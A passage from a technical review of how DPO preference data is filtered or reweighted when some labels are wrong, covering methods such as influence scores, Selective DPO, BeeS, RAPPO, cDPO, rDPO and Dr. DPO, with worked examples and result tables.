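Deng and colleagues tested a related score that compares how predictable each response is with and without its prompt. Training on the highest-scoring pairs gave a win rate of 72.05% on UltraFeedback but only 1.75% on TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit summaries, where training on the lowest-scoring pairs gave 55.25%. A developer with a new dataset would therefore not know whether to keep the highest- or lowest-scoring pairs.

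### Influence scores

All the scores so far look for symptoms of a bad pair. An influence score estimates whether training on the pair would help the model with other pairs. The direct way to find out is to train with and without the pair and compare the loss on a validation set, but doing this for N pairs takes N + 1 training runs. Influence functions estimate the result from gradients instead:

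influence(d) ≈ ∇L_val(θ) · ∇ℓ(θ; d).

Here ℓ(θ; d) is the DPO loss on pair d, L_val is the average loss on the validation set, and θ is the model's current parameters. A small training step on d moves the parameters against the gradient of ℓ, which lowers the validation loss if the two gradients point in similar directions and raises it if they point in opposite ones. In a made-up model with two parameters and a validation gradient of (2, 1), a pair with gradient (1, 1) has an influence of 3 and lowers the validation loss, while a pair with gradient (−1, 0.5) has an influence of −1.5 and raises it.

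The full formula also contains the inverse of the Hessian, a matrix of second derivatives that describes the curvature of the loss. A language model's Hessian is far too large to invert, so Zhang and colleagues replace it with the identity matrix, a common shortcut that gives the simple product above.

They calculated influence for 5,000 UltraFeedback pairs, using another 3,000 for validation and 300 for testing. The models were Qwen3-0.6B and Llama-3.2-1B. After each of five DPO epochs, they divided the 5,000 pairs into thirds by influence and continued training on each third separately.

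As expected, training on the low-influence third reduced training loss, but test loss rose and the average test margin dropped below zero. More surprisingly, test loss on the high-influence third fell at first and then rose, even though the average test margin kept growing. Zhang and colleagues explain this as overfitting, in which a few pairs gain very large margins while the margins of many others shrink. The middle third was the only one on which test loss fell steadily as the margin rose.

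They therefore keep pairs with medium influence and discard those with the highest and lowest, a rule they call the truncated influence function. High scores may be unreliable because influence is calculated as if the validation labels were correct. A pair can score highly by pushing the model towards quirks of the validation sample. The cutoffs have to be tuned, and the evidence for discarding the top third comes from small models and 300 test pairs.

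Computing influence is slow. With Llama-3.2-1B on one H100 graphics processor, processing the validation set took about four hours and scoring the 5,000 pairs took another six. At that rate, scoring a 61,000-pair version of UltraFeedback would take more than three days, even with a model this small.

Zhang and colleagues propose two cheaper substitutes. One is the ordinary DPO margin, whose correlation with influence was 0.67 on Llama-3.2-1B. The other, LossDiff, compares the pair's loss under the current model with its loss under an auxiliary model trained on the validation set:

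LossDiff(d) = ℓ(θ; d) − ℓ(θ_val; d).

A positive value means moving towards the validation data makes the pair easier to fit. The second term is close to a held-out DPO loss because the validation set does not contain the pair. On Qwen3-0.6B, LossDiff had a correlation of 0.77 with influence.

The final rule, LossDiff-IRM, keeps a pair only if both of its scores fall in their middle ranges. After one epoch, its selections had an overlap of 0.77–0.78 with those of the truncated influence function, compared with 0.67–0.70 for either score alone. Scoring the 5,000 pairs with Llama-3.2-1B took five minutes instead of ten hours, not counting the short training runs that produce the two models.

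The method tolerates random errors in the validation set. With up to 40% of the validation labels flipped, training on the selected data still often produced a better model than training on the full dataset. A systematic error would be more troublesome, because if the validation labels favour long answers, a pair that rewards length will look helpful. The influence of the pair about dates would then depend on whether the validation set mostly rewards correct answers or long ones.

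### Does a pair's value depend on the model?

Zhang and colleagues argue that a preference pair's usefulness depends on the model being trained. They found that the sets LossDiff-IRM selected overlapped more within the Pythia family of models than between families, and that selecting pairs for each model usually beat filtering by GPT-4 ratings or a reward model. The second comparison is weaker evidence because LossDiff-IRM also differs from those filters in other ways, such as using a validation set.

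SeRA's selections were much more stable. Ko and colleagues compared the pairs kept for TinyLlama, Pythia-2.8B and Mistral-7B using Jaccard similarity, the number of pairs in both sets divided by the number in at least one. The similarity was at least 0.83 between any two models. Each set contains 70% of the data, so two random selections would have a similarity of about 0.54. At 0.83, about 78% of the pairs dropped for one model were also dropped for the other, compared with 30% by chance.

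The two studies could both be right. SeRA removes only the pairs with the lowest margins, which should include many reversed ones, and a reversed label is wrong for every model. LossDiff-IRM also removes pairs from the top of the range, and whether a pair is too easy or too hard may depend more on the model. Data that Deng and colleagues selected using a small Llama model also worked well for Mistral and Qwen models, which suggests that at least some of a pair's value carries over from one model to another. A developer can probably reuse the results of a search for bad labels across models, but has less reason to reuse judgements about difficulty.

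### Large or small margins

Some researchers have improved models by selecting pairs with large reward-model margins, and others by selecting pairs with small absolute DPO margins. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?*, point out that these rules can conflict on the same pair. For example, if both margins are large, the label looks clear, but the model already separates the responses and has little left to learn from them.

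Their solution starts from the derivation of DPO. In the ideal model, the DPO margin equals the difference between the two responses' true rewards. Huang and colleagues use a reward model's scores in place of the true rewards and measure how far the model still has to go:

M_AP = |r(chosen) − r(rejected)| − |m|.

This score is the alignment potential, M_AP, and the method keeps the pairs where it is highest. Computing it requires both the reward-model scores and the DPO margin, so it takes as much compute as the two together. β sets the balance between its two terms. As β approaches zero, M_AP ranks pairs by reward-model margin alone, and as β becomes very large, it ranks them by how small |m| is.

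The absolute values guard against errors by the reward model. In one example, the reward model scored a wrong answer 6.2 higher than the correct one, while the language model favoured the correct one, giving m = −5.5. Without absolute values, the pair's score would be 6.2 + 5.5 = 11.7, nearly seven times the dataset's average. With them, it is 0.7, below the average of about 1.3. Huang and colleagues had GPT-4 re-judge the top 10% of pairs under each version of the score. GPT-4 agreed with the reward model's labels noticeably more often on the pairs selected by M_AP.

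The drawback of this protection is that M_AP gives the same score whether m is −5.5 or +5.5. If the reward model had been right in that example, M_AP would still have ranked the pair low, even though the language model had a serious mistake to correct. The absolute value around the reward difference is harmless in Huang and colleagues' datasets because the reward model assigned the labels, so the difference is always positive. With human labels, a reward model that strongly disagreed with the label would raise the score as much as one that strongly agreed.

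The protection also works only when the two models disagree with about equal strength. For the pair about dates, M_AP is 3.0 − 1.2 = 1.8. If other pairs scored as they did in Huang and colleagues' data, 1.8 would be above average, and the reversed pair might well stay in.

Part of the dispute comes from using "small" in two senses. Selecting pairs with small |m| removes both strongly negative and strongly positive margins. SeRA also removes strongly negative margins, so both approaches would drop the pairs most likely to be reversed. The disagreement is about whether pairs with margins near zero are more useful than pairs with large positive margins.

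Deng and colleagues tested this by training Llama-3.2-3B on 2,000 pairs from each part of the range. The table gives the win rates.

| Dataset | Most positive DPO margins | Near zero | Most negative | Random pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR | 30.75% | 43.00% | 19.75% | 46.50% |
| HH-RLHF | 92.25% | 81.25% | 32.00% | 84.25% |
| UltraFeedback | 89.81% | 77.14% | 37.02% | 82.86% |

Pairs with large positive margins worked better than pairs with near-zero margins on two datasets. Near-zero margins worked better on the third, but random selection beat both there. Pairs with strongly negative margins did badly on every dataset, so the case for removing them is much stronger than the case for favouring either large positive or near-zero margins.

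Deng and colleagues favour large margins for a theoretical reason. Label noise weakens learned preferences, an effect they call parameter shrinkage. Pairs with large observed margins are less likely to be reversed, and errors in those margins tend to exaggerate the true preference, so selecting these pairs strengthens the learned preferences again. The two effects may not cancel, and Deng and colleagues note that training on such clear-cut pairs needs early stopping or some other restraint to keep the parameters from growing indefinitely.

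Chi Zhang, Jiacheng Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Data-efficient Online Training for Direct Alignment in LLMs*, object that a wide score gap is of little value if the model has already learned the preference. They criticise both *Less is More* and SeRA for ignoring the model's current state, which is unfair to SeRA, whose margin comes from the model itself. They instead propose preference perplexity, which estimates the size of a pair's gradient from the current model's log-probabilities. The score needs only one inference pass of the current model and none of the reference model, because they assume the two stay close during training. But a reversed pair can also produce a large gradient, so the score depends on reliable labels.

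A third possibility is that the quality of the chosen response matters more than the margin. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) argues that once the two responses differ enough, making the rejected one worse helps little. On this view, wide margins help mainly because they tend to come with better chosen responses. A pair rated 5 and 4 could then be more useful than one rated 3 and 1, although every margin-based score would rank it lower.

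### Merging several margins into one probability

Deng and colleagues found only a weak correlation between reward-model margins and DPO margins in UltraFeedback. Many pairs with a high DPO margin had a strongly negative reward-model margin, and vice versa. Deng and colleagues therefore combine the two margins into a single estimate of the probability that the label is correct.

Each margin m_i is first converted to a probability between 0 and 1:

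p_i = (clip(m_i, L, U) − L)/(U − L).

The clip function replaces any value below L with L and any value above U with U, so that a few extreme margins can't dominate. The developer chooses L and U. The probabilities are then merged by Bayes' rule, on the assumption that the sources make independent errors:

P = ∏p_i / [∏p_i + ∏(1 − p_i)].

This amounts to multiplying the odds from each source. A probability of 0.5 doesn't change the result, and two sources at 0.9 give 0.99.

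For the pair about dates, suppose the reward-model margin has limits of −4 and 4, so that 3.0 becomes a probability of 0.875, or odds of 7 to 1 in favour of the label. The DPO margin, which Deng and colleagues calculate without β, is −12. With limits of −20 and 20, it becomes a probability of 0.2, or odds of 1 to 4. The merged odds are 7 × 1/4 = 1.75, a probability of 0.64, so the method would still rate the reversed label as more likely right than wrong. But Deng and colleagues keep only the highest-ranked pairs, often a tenth of the dataset, and a pair at 0.64 would be unlikely to be among them.

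Clipping also means that any single source sets the merged probability to zero if its margin is at or below L. If another source's margin is at or above U, the formula becomes zero divided by zero, which an implementation has to handle separately.

The assumption of independence is harder to fix. If a reward model and a small DPO-trained model both favour long answers, the formula counts the same bias twice. Deng and colleagues found that DPO margins from models of the same family are strongly correlated, so adding several of them makes this worse. If two such models each gave a probability of 0.8, the merged probability would be 0.94, even if the second model added almost no new information.

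## What filters remove and what they gain

Any method that reuses doubtful pairs has to outperform deleting them, which has often worked well in published experiments. An early filter, *Filtered Direct Preference Optimization* (fDPO, 2024), dropped a pair during training if a reward model scored an answer from the model being trained above the pair's chosen response. Later filters keep anything from 2% of a dataset to nearly all of it, and their designers disagree about which pairs are harmful.

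### Removing the pairs a model finds hardest

Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, argue that some correctly labelled pairs are beyond a model's capacity, and that training on them makes the model worse. Their filter, Selective DPO, splits the dataset at random three times, trains two scoring models for each split, and ranks pairs by their average held-out DPO loss. The final model trains only on the half with the lowest average loss, starting with the easiest pairs. The six scoring models need as much training as three full runs.

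The ranking seems to reflect a stable property of the pairs. For 300 held-out pairs, Gao, Li and colleagues recorded the training step after which the DPO margin stayed above 0.4. Across 40 runs, with four models each trained on ten subsets, the models learned the pairs in much the same order. Held-out loss ranked the pairs almost identically to this slower measure, with correlations of 0.92–0.93.

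On UltraFeedback, Selective DPO raised Mistral-7B's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 15.1% to 27.1%, and Llama-3-8B's from 18.2% to 24.9%. On Arena-Hard, Mistral's win rate rose from 10.4% to 17.0% and Llama's from 15.9% to 24.1%. The 9–16% gains reported in the abstract are for raw win rates, which rose more than the length-controlled ones. Gao, Li and colleagues acknowledge that their method favours long responses.

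The DPO figures in this comparison come from an earlier paper, so differences in set-up may explain part of the gap. In another experiment, which was fairer to DPO, the researchers tuned its learning rate on the full dataset and reused it for the filtered data. Across four models, including the harder pairs in training lowered the win rate, as judged by a reward model, by 9.4%.

WPO, a DPO variant that reweights pairs without removing any, also achieved much of the gain from filtering. Its length-controlled win rates in the same comparison were 24.4% with Mistral and 23.1% with Llama.

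*Keep the Best, Forget the Rest* (Zhu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) proposes RAPPO, which removes far fewer pairs and does so during training. In each batch, RAPPO finds the pairs where π_ref(chosen|x)/π_ref(rejected|x) ≤ τ, with τ close to 1. These are roughly the pairs where the reference model gives the rejected response a higher probability than the chosen one. Of these, it skips the q pairs with the highest current loss, then trains on the rest of the batch. This requires only a few lines of code and no scoring models.

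Removing so few pairs can matter because DPO gives the most weight to pairs that the model ranks opposite to their labels. If these pairs have a margin of −2 and the rest have a margin of 2, as in the earlier example, four of them in a batch of 32 would have slightly more total weight than the other 28.

In a test of controlled text generation, Zhu and colleagues report a reward score of 1.551 for DPO and 1.663 for RAPPO when it dropped at most one pair from each batch of 32. Dropping up to four pairs gave 1.681, and dropping up to eight gave 1.643. Toxicity fell from 6.30% with DPO to 2.64% when RAPPO dropped at most one pair and 2.28% when it dropped up to four. Most of the gain came from removing about 3% of the data.

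The results on PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, are harder to interpret. Zhu and colleagues report a helpfulness score of 0.693, 34.8% above DPO, and a harmlessness score of 0.357, 21.0% below it. They present both as gains, which makes sense only if a lower harmlessness score means less harm. If a higher score is better, as the name suggests, the filter made the model less safe.

### Hard pairs and wrong labels

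A reversed label also produces a high held-out loss, so the capacity claim depends on ruling out label error. To check for label error, Gao, Li and colleagues trained Mistral-7B on about 7,000 pairs from the data company Argilla, ordered from easiest to hardest. The win rate fell when training reached the hardest pairs, and swapping the labels on the hardest 40% did not prevent the fall.

But if 30% of the hard pairs had been mislabelled, swapping the labels on all of them would have left 70% mislabelled. The test makes it unlikely that most hard pairs are mislabelled, but a large minority could be.

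A more selective test on UltraFeedback swapped labels only where a reward model disagreed with them. This raised the length-controlled win rate by 0.3 points for Mistral and 0.9 for Llama, far less than Selective DPO did. This swapping relies on the reward model being right about the hardest pairs to judge. Gao, Li and colleagues also tried changing the learning rate and mixing random pairs into each batch, in case the model was forgetting the easy ones, but neither change helped.

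Their best evidence for the capacity claim comes from comparing model sizes. They trained Qwen-2.5 models on the Argilla data, ordered from easy to hard, and estimated that the win rate peaked after 64% of the data for the 3-billion-parameter model, 71% for the 7-billion and 81% for the 14-billion. A reversed label is wrong for a model of any size, so label error alone would not obviously produce this pattern. However, larger models may tolerate more noise, as Im and Li found when they compared Llama models of 8 and 3 billion parameters.

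The pairs suggest a mixture of causes. Gao, Li and colleagues print three examples from each of three points in the difficulty ranking for Mistral. Those around the 60th percentile, where performance starts to decline, have correct labels but need skills such as adding a 15-digit number or translating Japanese into Filipino. They consider two of the three hardest pairs mislabelled. In one of these, the prompt asks only for punctuation, but the chosen response adds a long description of the Alaskan coast, while the rejected response does only what was asked.

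Style may also affect the ranking. In all three of the easiest pairs, the rejected response is full of giggling and bouncing, while in one of the hardest, the chosen response has a similar gushing style. A model that has learned to avoid this style would assign such a pair a high loss, regardless of how difficult the question is. Nine examples are too few to show how often this happens. But label error probably accounts for some of the harm from hard pairs, since they hurt performance more on UltraFeedback than on Argilla's cleaner dataset.

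### Keeping only the clearest pairs

Deng and colleagues delete much more. Their method, BeeS, merges margins and often keeps just a tenth of the dataset. They justify this by arguing that noisy labels weaken learned preferences, an effect called parameter shrinkage.

In their analysis, a response's reward is a weighted sum of its features, and the labeller chooses based on the difference between two rewards plus a random error. Suppose the true difference is 2 and the error is +2 or −2 with equal probability. The labeller sees a difference of 4 or 0, and picks the better response with probability σ(4) = 0.982 or σ(0) = 0.5. The average is 0.741, which is the probability the Bradley-Terry model would give for a difference of 1.05. Training on these labels would therefore produce a preference about half as strong as the true one.

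If a developer kept only the cases where the labeller saw a difference of 4, the learned preference would be twice as strong as the true one.

Noise probably does most of its harm in ways other than shrinking the model's preferences. If every preference shrank by the same factor, the model would still rank responses correctly, and a smaller β would restore the strength of its preferences. But Wu and colleagues found that lowering β did not make up for flipping 40% of the labels.

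Deng and colleagues' results do not depend on this theory. They trained Llama-3-8B for two epochs on 6,000 selected pairs, 6,000 random pairs or the full dataset of about 60,000 pairs. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2. Llama-UltraFeedback replaces the original responses with ones sampled from a Llama model.

| Starting model and dataset | Before DPO | Random 6,000 | Selected 6,000 | Full dataset |
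|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base, UltraFeedback | 9.61% | 12.33% | 19.53% | 17.32% |
| Instruct, UltraFeedback | 22.92% | 22.74% | 30.03% | 28.64% |
| Base, Llama-UltraFeedback | 9.61% | 11.58% | 21.67% | 19.92% |
| Instruct, Llama-UltraFeedback | 22.92% | 31.51% | 36.36% | 32.31% |

Training on the selected pairs beat training on the full dataset by 1.4 to 4.1 points. Deng and colleagues summarise the gain as around 4%, which fits the raw win rates better. In tests on other models, the gain was 8.0 points for Mistral-7B and 6.5 for Qwen-2.5-7B, but only 0.2 for Qwen-2.5-14B. The 14B result would fit the claim that larger models can use more of the data, but it is a single result.

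Clear-cut pairs can also harm training when β is too low. When Deng and colleagues trained two instruction-tuned models on 6,000 large-margin pairs with β = 0.01, the models sometimes produced repeated or garbled text. Win rates fell by more than ten points, and the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses both dropped sharply. This likelihood displacement occurred on pairs with clear labels, so removing near-ties does not prevent it.

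Selecting pairs with large reward margins also worked poorly on HelpSteer3, a newer preference dataset. In *When Data Is the Algorithm*, Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) kept only the 40% of pairs with the largest reward-model margins. Scores for both Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B fell by 0.2 to 1.5 points on the two benchmark collections they used. Keeping every pair whose chosen response had the higher reward, however small the margin, raised scores by 0.3 to 0.5 points. The second rule probably kept many more pairs, so the difference may partly reflect the amount of data.

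Annotators' confidence also seems to be a weak guide to which pairs to remove. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) reports that removing the pairs annotators were least confident about from MultiPref gave modest gains on Arena-Hard and in length-controlled win rate, but slightly lowered the raw win rate on AlpacaEval 2.

### Better pairs or less training

A model trained on a tenth of the data also takes a tenth as many steps, and a long DPO run can itself make a model worse, so a filter's gain may come from shorter training rather than better data. The simplest way to separate the two effects is to train on a random subset of the same size. Of the four main filters discussed here, only BeeS has this control in its main results.

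Shorter training does not explain the gain with 6,000 pairs. In all four rows of the table, the selected subset did better than the full dataset, while the random subset did worse, by 0.8 to 8.3 points.

The results with 2,000 pairs and a smaller model, Llama-3.2-3B, were less consistent. On TL;DR, the win rate was 36.75% with the full dataset, 46.50% with random pairs and 83.25% with selected pairs. Training on fewer pairs, even random ones, therefore accounted for about ten points of the improvement. On UltraFeedback, the win rates were 80.99%, 82.86% and 91.68%, in the same order. On HH-RLHF, the full dataset did best, with 92.00% against 84.25% for random pairs and 90.25% for selected pairs. However, the test had only 400 prompts, and the full dataset's lead over the selected pairs is within sampling error. Deng and colleagues thus show that careful selection is much better than random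 selection, but its benefit over using all the data depends on the dataset.

The closest thing to a control for Selective DPO is ordinary DPO's progress through a randomly ordered epoch. Halfway through, the model has seen a random half of the data. Gao, Li and colleagues plot win rates over these runs and report that models trained on the easier pairs did consistently better. They also found that shuffling the easy pairs worked about as well as presenting them in order, so the benefit came mainly from leaving out the hard ones. A half-finished run is only a rough substitute for a complete run on half the data, because learning rates usually fall towards the end of training.

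Choosing examples only because they are easy is not enough either. When Gao, Li and colleagues kept too small a share of the data, performance fell again because the model was trained on only the simplest comparisons.

At its best setting, RAPPO removes at most an eighth of each batch and still updates the model on every batch, so its gains are unlikely to come from training less. But the conference poster compares RAPPO only with methods that keep every pair, so it does not show how much better RAPPO's rule is than dropping pairs at random.

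### What goes out with the bad pairs

The fullest account of what a filter removes comes from Djuhera and colleagues, who built a dataset called UltraMix from five public ones. Their main point of comparison was TuluDPO, a mixture of about 270,000 pairs. A language model rated the prompts and a reward model scored the responses. The first version of the filter kept a pair only if it met these conditions:

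- The prompt was good or excellent and not very easy.
- The chosen response scored higher than the rejected one.
- The chosen response's score was above the 25th percentile for its dataset, or the 80th for a dataset made up entirely of code.

Removing duplicate prompts as well left 170,000 pairs, 37% fewer than in TuluDPO. The average over 14 benchmarks rose from 53.96 to 54.16 for Llama-3.1-8B and from 59.56 to 60.48 for Qwen-2.5-7B. However, both models got worse at coding and following precise instructions, and the average fell for two of the six other models tested.

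The filter removed a disproportionate number of reasoning problems and requests for information. The paper contains two inconsistent breakdowns of TuluDPO. In one, the share of information requests falls from 48.6% to 28.5% after filtering, and in the other it falls from 38.3% to 31.4%. The share of reasoning problems also falls in both.

Djuhera and colleagues then put back 17,000 pairs, mainly to increase the amount of maths and code, followed by 3,000 information and reasoning pairs with only average prompts but high-scoring responses. The final UltraMix has 190,000 pairs, 30% fewer than TuluDPO, and gave all eight models a higher average score, by 1.1 to 2.5 points.

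The last addition, of 3,000 pairs, coincided with gains of 0.7 points for Llama and 0.4 for Qwen, which suggests that the filter on prompt quality had discarded useful pairs. But the added pairs may not explain all of the gains, because the number of pairs from UltraFeedback fell from about 17,000 to 8,000 at the same stage, according to the paper's figures. About a fifth of UltraMix also comes from datasets other than TuluDPO, so the final result reflects new data as well as filtering.

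Selective DPO had a more obvious drawback. The table compares it with ordinary DPO on GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems, and TruthfulQA, a set of questions that are easy to answer with a common misconception.

| Model | GSM8K, DPO | GSM8K, Selective DPO | TruthfulQA, DPO | TruthfulQA, Selective DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 30.40 | 14.48 | 53.11 | 51.95 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 82.79 | 80.44 | 60.92 | 63.80 |
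| Llama-3-8B | 54.81 | 48.75 | 53.45 | 51.34 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 44.43 | 43.67 | 56.96 | 54.67 |

Maths scores fell for every model, and truthfulness scores fell for three of the four. Gao, Li and colleagues attribute the large fall in Mistral's maths score partly to removing difficult maths pairs and partly to formatting, since the model often gave the right answer in a conversational style that the test did not accept. When they kept 60% of the data instead of 50%, Mistral's scores recovered to 28.58 on GSM8K and rose to 57.21 on TruthfulQA, above ordinary DPO. A modest change in the cutoff can therefore greatly affect skills that AlpacaEval 2 barely tests.

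Filtering doesn't always reduce truthfulness. The first version of UltraMix raised TruthfulQA scores from 56.78 to 61.45 for Llama and from 54.46 to 57.60 for Qwen. The effect probably depends on which pairs are removed, and this varies considerably between filters. Gao, Li and colleagues divided pairs into easy, medium and hard, and found that rating gaps and reward-model margins overlapped heavily across the three groups. A filter based on either score would therefore have kept many of the pairs that Selective DPO deletes.

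Deleting a pair with a bad label also removes any good response in it. In the earlier pair about dates, a filter that catches the reversed label throws away the correct answer. Filtering out the punctuation example likewise discards the better response, which was marked as rejected. If a filter removes a near-tie between two good answers, the developer loses both, and the prompt too if no other pair contains it.

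## Losses that keep every pair and limit the damage

Developers can keep the good responses in badly labelled pairs by training on every pair with a loss that limits the harm from wrong labels. Some of these losses apply one correction to the whole dataset, based on an estimate of how often labels are flipped. Others give each pair its own weight and update it during training.

### Correcting for a single flip rate

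Eric Mitchell, one of DPO's developers, proposed conservative DPO (cDPO) in a 2023 note. It assumes that every label has the same probability ε of pointing the wrong way. Let L(m) = −log σ(m) be the ordinary DPO loss on a pair with margin m. Swapping the labels changes the sign of the margin, so the swapped pair has a loss of L(−m). cDPO takes a weighted average of the two:

cDPO loss = (1 − ε) · L(m) + ε · L(−m).

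Plain DPO's gradient factor, σ(−m), is always positive, so training keeps pushing the margin m up. Under cDPO the factor is σ(−m) − ε. It reaches zero at m = log((1 − ε)/ε), which is 1.39 when ε = 0.2, and beyond that point training pulls the margin back down. This prevents the model from memorising a reversed pair with an ever larger margin.

The drawback is that cDPO further weakens preferences that noise has already weakened. In the earlier group of similar pairs, where a fifth are reversed, plain DPO settles at a margin of 1.39, equivalent to an 80% preference for the better response. cDPO with ε = 0.2 adds label smoothing on top of this noise, which lowers the preference to 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% and the margin to 0.75.

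Robust DPO (rDPO), the method introduced in *Provably Robust DPO*, corrects in the opposite direction. It looks for a loss whose average over noisy labels equals the ordinary loss on the correct label. Suppose the loss puts a weight u on the pair as labelled and v on the pair with its labels swapped. If the correct label gives a margin of m, the average loss is

[(1 − ε)u + εv] · L(m) + [(1 − ε)v + εu] · L(−m).

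For this to equal L(m), the first bracket must be 1 and the second 0. Solving the two equations gives u = (1 − ε)/(1 − 2ε) and v = −ε/(1 − 2ε), so that

rDPO loss = [(1 − ε) · L(m) − ε · L(−m)]/(1 − 2ε),

where m is now the margin under the recorded label. At ε = 0.2 the weights are 1.33 and −0.33. A correctly labelled pair with m = 2 then has a loss of 1.33 × 0.127 − 0.33 × 2.127 = −0.540. If its label were reversed, the loss would be 2.794. The average, 0.8 × (−0.540) + 0.2 × 2.794, is 0.127, exactly the ordinary loss on the correct label.

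The gradient factor in rDPO is σ(−m) + ε/(1 − 2ε), so rDPO adds a constant where cDPO subtracts one. At ε = 0.2, the factor is 0.452 for a pair with m = 2 and 1.214 for a pair with m = −2. The second pair has less than three times as much influence as the first, compared with about seven times under plain DPO.

One drawback of this correction is variance, because the loss on a pair depends heavily on whether its label is right. For a pair with a true margin of 2, the standard deviation of the loss is 1.3 at ε = 0.2, 4.9 at ε = 0.4 and 9.9 at ε = 0.45. Dropping the divisor 1 − 2ε reduces these standard deviations but shrinks the useful signal by the same proportion. *Provably Robust DPO* bounds the resulting error for a simplified class of models, and the bound grows as 1/(1 − 2ε). The number of pairs needed to keep the bound constant therefore grows as 1/(1 − 2ε)², as in Im and Li's analysis.

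The other drawback is that the loss on a single pair has no lower limit. As m grows, L(m) approaches zero while L(−m) grows roughly in line with m, so at ε = 0.2 the rDPO loss keeps falling towards −m/3. Its gradient factor never drops below 0.33, whereas plain DPO's is only 0.002 by m = 6, so rDPO keeps raising m long after plain DPO has almost stopped. The correction is right on average, but a large model can memorise individual pairs, including reversed ones, and rDPO keeps raising m on those too.

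The exact likelihood of the noisy labels avoids this problem. Its loss is −log[(1 − ε)σ(m) + εσ(−m)], which never exceeds 1.61 at ε = 0.2. *Provably Robust DPO* rejects this loss because its average differs from the clean loss, and shows that the cDPO loss is an upper bound on it. But with unlimited data, the exact-likelihood loss has its minimum at the correct margin, which matters more than its value there.

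### Later tests of cDPO and rDPO

*Provably Robust DPO* reports that rDPO withstood label noise better than plain DPO and cDPO on film reviews and HH-RLHF. Other teams have since found the same. When Wu and colleagues flipped 40% of the labels in HH-RLHF, rDPO's preference accuracy was 1.9 points higher than plain DPO's and its win rate was 4.5 points higher. cDPO's accuracy was only 0.1 points higher than plain DPO's, and its win rate was 3.3 points lower.

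Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026) compared rDPO and cDPO with plain DPO in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on about 20,000 UltraFeedback pairs with 10%, 20% or 30% of the labels flipped. They gave rDPO and cDPO the true flip rate, which a developer with real data would not know. A reward model then compared each trained model's answers with those of a model trained by plain DPO on the original labels, so a 50% win rate would mean that the flips had done no harm. Averaged over the three flip rates, rDPO won 45.3% of comparisons, plain DPO 40.7% and cDPO 36.8%.

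cDPO's poor results are what its double smoothing would predict, although label smoothing is not always harmful. *Provably Robust DPO* cites work in which the same loss made reward models more resistant to noise.

Simulations by Luo and colleagues suggest why rDPO recovers only part of the loss. They used a linear model whose true preferences they knew, and flipped 10–40% of the labels at random. rDPO reduced the relative error of the estimated preferences from 0.632 to 0.406, but the error in their direction stayed at 0.383 radians, compared with 0.150 when the labels were correct. So rDPO restored the strength of the preferences but did not reduce the sampling error that noisy labels add to their direction. The exact-likelihood approach did slightly better, with a relative error of 0.385 and a directional error of 0.374 radians.

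When the flips depended on an irrelevant feature, the error in direction rose to 0.59 radians for both plain DPO and rDPO. A single flip rate can't describe flips like these. When no labels were flipped, rDPO's correction raised the relative error to 0.445, compared with 0.162 for plain DPO.

### Favouring pairs that the model already ranks correctly

Wu and colleagues' Dr. DPO needs no estimate of the flip rate. Its loss is

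−β′ · log(average of exp(−L(m)/β′)),

where the average runs over the pairs and β′ is a new setting, separate from DPO's β. At the default β′ = 1 this simplifies to −log(average of σ(m)).

This multiplies each pair's usual gradient factor by a weight proportional to σ(m)^(1/β′), which is small when the model disagrees with the label. At β′ = 1, the combined factor is proportional to σ(m) · σ(−m), which is 0.105 at both m = 2 and m = −2, so the two pairs have equal influence. At β′ = 0.5, the pair with m = 2 has about seven times as much influence as the other, the reverse of plain DPO. A very large β′ gives plain DPO again.

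The Dr. DPO formula uses whichever dataset within some distance of the real one has the highest average log-likelihood. Wu and colleagues present this as distributionally robust optimisation, but that normally means training against the least favourable nearby dataset, not the most favourable. In their example, two pairs have log-likelihoods of −0.1 and −1.0, and Dr. DPO with β′ = 0.1 gives them weights of 2.0 and 0.0. Training against the least favourable dataset would emphasise the second pair. Dr. DPO is better understood as relying on the assumption that low-likelihood pairs are mislabelled, which fails for correctly labelled pairs that the model has yet to learn.

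Maximising the average of σ(m) works well against random label flips. Since σ(m) and σ(−m) add up to one, flipping a share ε of the labels changes the average from σ(m) to ε + (1 − 2ε) · σ(m). For any ε below one half, whatever maximises the clean average also maximises the noisy one. However, the loss no longer reflects how strong a preference is. If the same pair had many labels, the best margin would be infinite for a 55–45 split as well as for a 95–5 one.

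On HH-RLHF, Dr. DPO had the highest preference accuracy at every flip rate. Its accuracy fell from 66.22% with no added flips to 58.83% with 40% of labels flipped, while its win rate rose from 56.67% to 61.65%. Flipping 40% of the labels should not improve a model, so differences of a few points in these win rates may just be variation between runs.

### Guarding against the worst case on uncertain labels

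DPO-PRO does use a worst case, but only for the labels. Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, assume that each pair comes with an estimated probability q that response A is better than response B. This could come from several annotators' votes, repeated queries to an AI judge, or a reward model. DPO-PRO replaces q with

q ± √(ρ · q(1 − q)),

choosing whichever sign raises the current loss and keeping the result between 0 and 1. The setting ρ controls how far the probability can move.

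For example, if q = 0.7 and ρ = 0.1, the probability can move by 0.145. Once the model favours A, DPO-PRO trains it as if q were 0.555, which lowers the ideal margin from 0.85 to 0.22. For any q between about 0.35 and 0.65, the adjustment is large enough to move q past 0.5, so the ideal margin becomes zero. DPO-PRO with ρ = 0.1 therefore treats a 60–40 split as a tie, which seems a reasonable way to handle a small-margin pair.

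If q is 0 or 1, the adjustment is zero and DPO-PRO is identical to plain DPO. It therefore does not protect a dataset with one yes-or-no label per pair unless the developer first replaces the labels with softer values such as 0.9 and 0.1.

Kim and colleagues trained Phi-3-mini, a small language model, on UltraFeedback. They treated a reward model's preference probabilities as the truth and mixed in a share α of the opposite preference. The table shows the share of prompts on which the reward model scored the trained model's answer above the dataset's chosen response.

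| Method | α = 0 | α = 0.3 | α = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 29.80% | 28.23% | 21.77% |
| Dr. DPO | 29.40% | 29.14% | 21.36% |
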